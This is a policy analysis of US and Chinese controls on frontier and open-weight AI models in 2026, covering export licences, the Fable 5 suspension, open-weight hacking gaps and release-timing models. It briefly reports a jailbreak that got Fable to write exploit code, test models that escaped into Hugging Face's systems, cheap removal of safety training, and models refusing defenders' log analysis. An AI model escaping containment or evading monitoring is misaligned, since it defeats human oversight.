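*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting all of a company's computing instead of single training runs. Each company would log every job on its chips, and auditors would check how much went to making models more capable. Better algorithms could not hide a project from this count, because the company would still be using the chips. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. The scheme requires auditors to have access inside the companies, which no American state law now provides on that scale.

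Testing what a model can do comes closest to the purpose of the laws. Anthropic wants regulators to examine a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors, and wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Its draft bill also included a test of expected harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This test reasonably describes what people fear, but it depends on a forecast that a company and a regulator could dispute for months. A compute threshold leaves less to dispute because it can be checked with arithmetic.

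Test results are also uncertain in ways that a count of operations is not. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the overall score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. The testers did work quickly, publishing their results a week after the model was announced and four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. A model can be tested only after it is trained, and what a regulator can do about a bad result depends on whether the developer still holds the only copy of the weights.

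## June to December 2026: licences for access to hosted models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, customers could use the models over the internet but could not download them. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop serving them to foreigners unless it had a licence. By that night no customer anywhere could use either model.

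### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

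Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein reports David Sacks as saying that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow technique that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known.

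At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too, some in the middle of a task.

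Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that ordinary licence applications do.

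On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline until he withdrew the controls on June 30 and returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

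Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in that result. If the result is right, the order denied foreign customers something they could get from a Chinese supplier. American software companies had often made the same complaint about encryption controls. Officials could reply that a much more dangerous model lay behind the safeguards, and that they feared what the next jailbreak might release.

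The government also gained influence over future releases. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. The second purpose of the encryption controls had been to gain this kind of influence over commercial products, and here officials obtained it in less than three weeks.

### Whether using a model is an export

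Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing this, but found no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreigner.

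Both provisions apply only if something crosses to a foreign person. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control:

| What it controls | Why export law might apply | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Whoever has them can run the model | Foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | The law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | Foreign users who could get such answers | Lutnick named the models, not any kind of answer |
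| Any use of the model | Use might count as a "release" of its technology | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as no export |

The case against the broadest reading rests mainly on what BIS had told companies. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS added in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

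The government's best argument for restricting access may be distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. If this works, giving someone access to a model gives them something close to the technology. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled programmer can also work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation also takes so many questions that a host can look for it. Limiting suspicious heavy use would address the danger more directly than barring all foreigners.

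The argument about dangerous answers is stronger, because a user plainly receives the answer. If Fable told a foreign customer how to build a controlled hacking tool, the law's definition of technology could well cover that answer. But the order also applied to a customer who wanted help with a cover letter. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, since officials can stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a fair defence of an emergency suspension lasting a few days, but Lutnick's requirement had no end date.

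A different law might have suited the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so American law can restrict services as well as items. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and a challenger could argue that this includes a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left the court much less reason to decide the case. Karn's and Bernstein's cases over encryption had also ended after officials loosened the rules. The government can therefore threaten to use the same power again, and a company that receives a letter is unlikely to ignore it while waiting for a judge to rule.

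### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to AI models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may ask officials whether a model qualifies. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

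Testing for ability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But a developer can check whether it has crossed a compute threshold by counting its own operations, whereas it has to ask the government where a classified ability threshold is set.

Trump's order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Even so, companies soon behaved as if they needed permission. At officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, which it had told the government about. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the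 models".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to licensing, because the government now sets the standard, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. The think tank has long criticised the president, and some of its fears are hypothetical, such as one political party getting a model before an election while the other waits. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main claim is still convincing, because OpenAI waited for approval that the law did not require after seeing what happened to its closest competitor.

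The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials had rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly. It compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If AI companies change or delay models after private conversations, a list of approved releases will be as misleading as the high approval rate for encryption licences in the 1990s, which did not count companies that officials had privately discouraged from applying.

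Critics have proposed ways to make the power more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of the dual-use list, with technical criteria that every developer could read. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by a judge. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law. The appeals panel in the Bernstein case demanded similar safeguards for the encryption rules. These safeguards would slow officials down, which is a problem if a model is dangerous, but a short emergency suspension followed by prompt review would avoid most of that problem.

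### The NSA's request

The government's next intervention concerned research rather than access. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an early version of Mythos. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

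The companies also had unpublished results. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

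Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether every company complied with the reported request for one. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

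In the voluntary review of the early 1980s, academics sent the NSA their papers and could ignore its objections. The reported request of 2026 went further, because it concerned whether companies should do the research at all. It also had a better chance of working, because two or three companies can restrict a result more easily than dozens of professors can, and their researchers depend less on publishing. The agency's interests have also changed. In 1980 it wanted to keep reading foreign messages, which new ciphers threatened. In December 2026 it was urging organisations to replace vulnerable encryption, so a delay in publishing attacks could give users time to do so. Outsiders have to take this change partly on trust, since the NSA still breaks codes.

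The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports her, because two competitors had found weaknesses independently. British intelligence had kept public-key encryption secret, but outsiders had the same idea a few years later. A few years could be enough to replace much of the internet's encryption, but if another laboratory may find the same weakness within months, keeping it secret is a poor reason to delay warning the people who rely on that encryption.

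### Immediate effect and lost trust

Anthropic stopped serving hundreds of millions of people within hours of the June order, an effect no encryption control ever achieved. In the 1990s, officials could refuse an export licence but could not reach the copies of PGP already on foreign computers, and a ban on new exports took years to influence what people used. The government could also restore access selectively, as it had with the 1998 list of countries whose banks could buy strong encryption.

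But harmless users and defenders lost access as quickly as attackers did. Mythos's approved partners lost a model they were using for defensive cybersecurity, while a hostile group could still use other models. The order also threatened to keep Anthropic's foreign engineers from helping to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a ban locks most American laboratories' engineers out of their own models, citing a foreign-born share of technical staff as high as 70 percent. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The order was still a step back from January 2000, when the government stopped requiring licences for foreign employees who worked on encryption.

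The longer-term harm is that customers abroad now know they can lose access to an American model. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with GPS, where they argue that the mere possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build alternatives. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, Russia restored its GLONASS network, and China developed BeiDou. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

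Galileo is the most useful part of the comparison because Europe was an American ally and still did not want to depend on American promises, while Russia and China had military reasons to want their own satellites however reliable GPS was. With AI, Washington has already cut off its allies without notice, whereas losing GPS was only a possibility for Europe. The cutoff was brief, however, and American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to oppose another.

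There is little evidence so far that customers have left because of the order. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and foreign developers advertised open-weight substitutes within days. But a model released the day after the shutdown must have been in preparation long before it, so those announcements are more a sign of good marketing than of a change in demand.

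Building a substitute for hosted AI models is also harder than it was for satellite navigation. A navigation system that works today will work about as well in five years, but a national AI model soon falls behind, and the cost of matching the leading models at least doubles each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to run existing open-weight models on computers they control, where no foreign government can switch them off.

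## Open-weight releases, 2025 to 2026

The open-weight models that a smaller country could run for itself are close behind the closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) from the benchmark scores of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed by about six months. The comparison excludes the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

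Keeping a model on its developer's servers can prevent unsupervised use of its abilities only until an open-weight developer catches up.

### The gap in hacking

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For hacking, the skill that worries governments most, Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. On October 16, Epoch AI estimated the hacking gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

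| Source of the estimate | Period | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The two hacking estimates for 2026 overlap, so they don't show whether the gap is still closing. Both predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that AISI published no results for individual models from its 2025 tests and used only a handful of simulated networks to measure longer attacks. AISI considers those networks weaker evidence than its set of 70 narrow tasks.

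AISI also estimated the price of one long attempt to attack a simulated network, with the model reading and writing 100 million tokens (pieces of text). At advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. These estimates exclude the attacker's labour, and a cheaper attempt may be more likely to fail.

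### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but kept it on its own servers for eleven days before publishing the weights. During those days, British and American government testers measured its hacking skills. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that they rated the top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking. K3's overall score rested on only 41 tasks. If a model solves half of them, chance alone could move its score by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the test could detect a large gap but not measure it precisely. The testers also had no authority over Moonshot, so a more alarming result could have warned defenders but not stopped the release.

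Moonshot itself did more to limit its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4.

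A developer has few other ways to limit a model that strangers will modify. Most safeguards train a model to refuse certain requests, and users can undo this cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Adding a skill that the model never learned is probably much harder, because someone has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. But leaving out a skill also hurts defenders, who need the same skills as attackers to find the flaws they have to fix.

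### American licences and Chinese developers

An American licence requirement for open weights would have failed the foreign-availability test in December 2026. It could have restricted Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but not Moonshot. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, a customer abroad could have downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months more advanced.

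In June, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. *Model Panic*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, puts that model within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Customers who wanted help with ordinary programming could probably have switched to it, but those who needed Mythos's skill at finding software flaws could not, if AISI's hacking estimate is right.

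When the policy debate began, Americans mostly feared that China would misuse American open models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes a dispute between people who feared this and people who defended openness on principle. By 2026 the best open models came from China, so Americans had to choose whether to compete. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. CEPA reports that the signers rejected a ban and that OpenAI joined them days later. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this result because it sells the computing power that such models run on, but that doesn't change the facts about Chinese releases.

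### What a government can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work against open-weight models at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Possible chokepoints are the decision to publish, the chips, the companies that rent out computing power and the websites that distribute weights.

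A government with authority over the developer can act before the weights are published. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing. American officials are in a weaker position. The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights, and Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating them.

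Restricting chips can slow the training of future models but does nothing about finished ones. CEPA thinks Washington should press its advantage in chips, because Huawei, China's main chip supplier, can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American companies can. Smuggling weakens the restrictions, and Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

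Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release their weights. A company short of chips struggles to serve millions of customers while it trains its next model, and Webster thinks this is one reason Chinese start-ups give their weights away and let others run them. Cheung and Wang likewise describe Beijing's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power. If they are right, chip controls have made it harder to restrict the release of weights.

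Few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, but anyone can rent some. A government could require its cloud companies to check who their customers are and cut off those who use a model for attacks. It can't give the same order to a cloud company in another country, and a careful attacker would use a foreign one.

Hugging Face, an American company, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. The U.S. government could order it to remove a model, but foreign websites could keep offering copies. Removal would be most useful in the first hours after publication, when the government would still know little about the model.

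### How far the comparison with PGP holds

Open weights spread much as PGP did. Copying costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy. Foreign suppliers exist in both cases, so a national rule mostly restrains that nation's own companies. American officials could investigate Zimmermann over PGP, but they have nobody to investigate over Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot is in China and broke no American rule by publishing it.

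One programmer wrote PGP, and by 1999 encryption products came from 35 countries. A government that wanted to stop the publication of strong encryption would have had to watch every competent programmer. Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and they are well known. Controlling publication is therefore much more practical for AI, provided that the government with jurisdiction over the company wants to do it.

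PGP also ran on the ordinary computers of its day, whereas Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too large for ordinary computers today. Its hardware requirements give governments time and a point of control, but the cost of using AI models is falling fast. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Users who don't need the strongest model can already choose a smaller one that needs far less memory.

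A published model also becomes outdated faster than an encryption program. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key in 1991 is still unreadable without the key. A model published today would be about three months behind the newest models at best, and well behind within a year, so defenders with newer models could find the same flaws and repair them first. The old model would still work against any organisation that had not made the repairs.

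The analogy with encryption is weakest on harm to other people. Encryption mostly protects its user. A criminal could use PGP to hide a message from the police, but not to break into a hospital's computers. A model that finds software flaws can help with such a break-in, and the victims may never have used AI. The security case for controlling such a model is therefore stronger than it ever was for encryption.

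Defenders need these models too, as the Hugging Face incident in July showed. After OpenAI's escaped test models got into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse. They first tried leading models on commercial servers, but those refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. An order blocking the download of Chinese weights would have left them without GLM 5.2. They might have managed with another model or with special permission from a provider, but nobody ran a controlled comparison.

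### Whether weights are speech

If the United States required a licence to publish weights, somebody would probably sue under the First Amendment. The appeals court in Junger's case compared source code to a musical score, but weights fit that comparison less well because training sets their billions of numbers automatically and nobody reads them from beginning to end. They are closer to object code, and the encryption cases left no ruling on that.

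A researcher could answer that people do learn from weights. They study how a model represents ideas, test why it fails and publish what they find, and none of this is possible through a chat window. That is a good argument for a scientist who shares a small model with colleagues, but it is less persuasive for a company whose customers only want to run the model. Judge Nelson made the same objection about encryption software in his dissent in Bernstein's case.

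Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because if officials left the protections out and a court later decided that weights are speech, the whole system could be struck down, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

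Such protections could follow the conditions the judges listed in Bernstein's case: a short deadline, quick court review and a burden of proof on the government. A company that wanted to publish a model might get an answer within 30 days. If officials refused, they would have to go to court and show that publication would cause real harm that the refusal would prevent. They would also have to address foreign availability, because a judge could ask how stopping an American model reduces the danger when a stronger Chinese one is free to download. Under the encryption rules, officials and Judge Richey had both been able to set that question aside.

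If the government misses a deadline and the company publishes its weights, no later ruling can undo the release. A law could address this by requiring the company to keep the weights private for a few more weeks while a judge decides.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Restriction is meant to buy time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey works out whom it delays by dividing the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have the means to look for alternatives. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Defenders are the people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

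The developer can keep the model hosted, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with very few. If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Commey gives each group a rate, λ, for how quickly it succeeds. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is:

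1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Publication gives everyone the model immediately, so by time *t* it has added something only for those who would still have been waiting. If the model is worth *q* to a group, the expected addition is:

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

The table applies this after one year, using Commey's own illustrative rates and setting *q* to 1 for everyone.

| Group | λ | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What publication adds |
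|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders longer than the adversaries it is aimed at, because these adversaries find substitutes faster. If they were slower than the defenders, they would wait longer. For example, if λ is 0.2 for the adversaries and 1.5 for the defenders, publication adds 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders, which is a strong case for keeping the model closed. In both examples, withholding delays opportunistic attackers most.

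Commey also calculates when giving defenders a head start works. They have to finish protecting their systems before the adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. At his baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5). A one-year head start then succeeds about 70 percent of the time, and a 30-day head start 18 percent. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps.

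To compare the four policies, he added estimates of harm, benefit and the downside of being unable to take weights back, and tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, hosting in 18 percent and publishing with few safeguards in 7 percent. Hosting came out best in only 2.5 percent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38 percent of those in the highest quarter.

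These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges and has no measured value for any of the rates. When he widened the ranges, the share won by hosting rose to 32 percent. His results can't settle the argument about release, but they show which facts would.

The model also fits open-weight releases badly. It assumes that each group finds its substitute independently and at a constant rate, but Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to both attackers and defenders on November 4. Commey acknowledges that his basic model leaves out such shared events. In a separate calculation, he gives both groups the weights at the same moment and lets each take a different time to put them to use. Immediate publication with safeguards then beats a head start for defenders only if defenders are quicker than sophisticated adversaries. Defenders will often be slower, because they have to write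 and test a repair and install it on every system they look after, while a criminal group may need only one working attack.

He also treats a substitute as either good enough or not. A model might match Mythos at finding flaws but not at breaking into a network without help. His baseline includes a one-time penalty for publication but none for hosting, although customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos overnight might think hosting deserves one too.

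### Moving the risk and holding models back

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions move the risk elsewhere unless governments offer a supervised alternative. Without one, he expects people to use unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies and turn to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can check what they do.

His evidence is indirect. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that workers ignore company rules, not that countries denied a model will find a more dangerous one. The smuggled chips show that some buyers evade controls, but not how many gave up. Still, his prediction would probably hold for the first months after an American ban on open weights, because the Chinese alternatives are better than the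 American models the ban would remove.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips to record training runs and limit large jobs unless their owners could show that the jobs followed the rules. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. But he emphasises that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so a limit on large jobs would not prevent it. Chips already in use would also lack the controls, and China would have to build them into its own chips.

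There is still a good case for holding some models back. Sophisticated states may find substitutes, but a teenager or a small criminal gang may not, and Commey's calculation shows that publication helps attackers like these most. Publishing a dangerous model is also a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can never withdraw a published one. Anthropic's safety policy follows this reasoning by requiring stronger protection as models become more capable, though Anthropic also profits from keeping models closed because it sells hosted access.

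The weakness in the case for withholding models is that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six months in hacking. Withholding a model therefore protects the public for about half a year, and only if people repair their systems in the meantime. To help with such repairs, the White House announced a clearinghouse named Gold Eagle on July 14, which receives reports of software flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that can fix them. The announcement did not include figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether withholding a model gave defenders a useful head start or only delayed their own access to it.

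### China's draft controls

Both arguments depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, which is up to Beijing. Chinese leaders have had good reasons to allow it. Webster mentions prestige, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on the prices of American rivals. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with free weights drawing customers towards the paid products around them.

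Signs of a change appeared in July 2026, when Reuters reported, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged support for "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai, but also called for security and control. Webster concluded that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

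By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which companies could freely publish basic models, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. On October 16 the government published a draft covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that partly fits this description. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or essential government work.

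Most AI technology would remain free to export, according to the Commerce Ministry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the exceptions, which make the draft almost a mirror image of what Washington did in June:

| What reaches a foreign user | United States, 2026 | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Licence needed for two Anthropic models for 18 days | Not covered |
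| Restricted technology in a model that runs on servers abroad | Rule on closed weights never enforced, removed in November | Covered |
| Newly published open weights | Not covered | Simplified licence if they contain restricted technology |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |

The Chinese draft fits the technology better because it controls the transfer of the weights, the last point at which a government can have an effect. The ministry justified it partly by the danger of AI that writes and alters malicious software on its own, which is similar to what American officials feared from Mythos.

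Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out, although the consultation ran until November 15. On October 22, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad. It said that companies could continue their business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026), so registration mainly gave officials a record of what leaves the country and a chance to object. American officials had valued the encryption licences of the 1990s for similar reasons.

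CNAS described the draft in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The evidence by early December was mixed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far, nineteen days after the draft appeared. But officials could make even a simplified licence harder to get without changing the rule.

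If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing, the argument from foreign availability would weaken within months. The best new open-weight models might then be American, and an American licence rule could control their release. Existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain, but they would fall further behind newer models each month. In September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An agreement between them on publication could cover most of the leading open-weight developers. Encryption had too many suppliers for any two governments to make such an agreement.

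## Models that run on phones and laptops

An agreement between the United States and China on publishing weights would matter least for the smallest models, because many more developers can train them. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, an ongoing comparison of models that fit on a phone, includes a dozen developers, among them a state research institute in Abu Dhabi.

### How a model fits on a phone

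A device has to hold a model in its working memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight:

| Model size | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 GB |
| 27 billion weights | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 350 GB |

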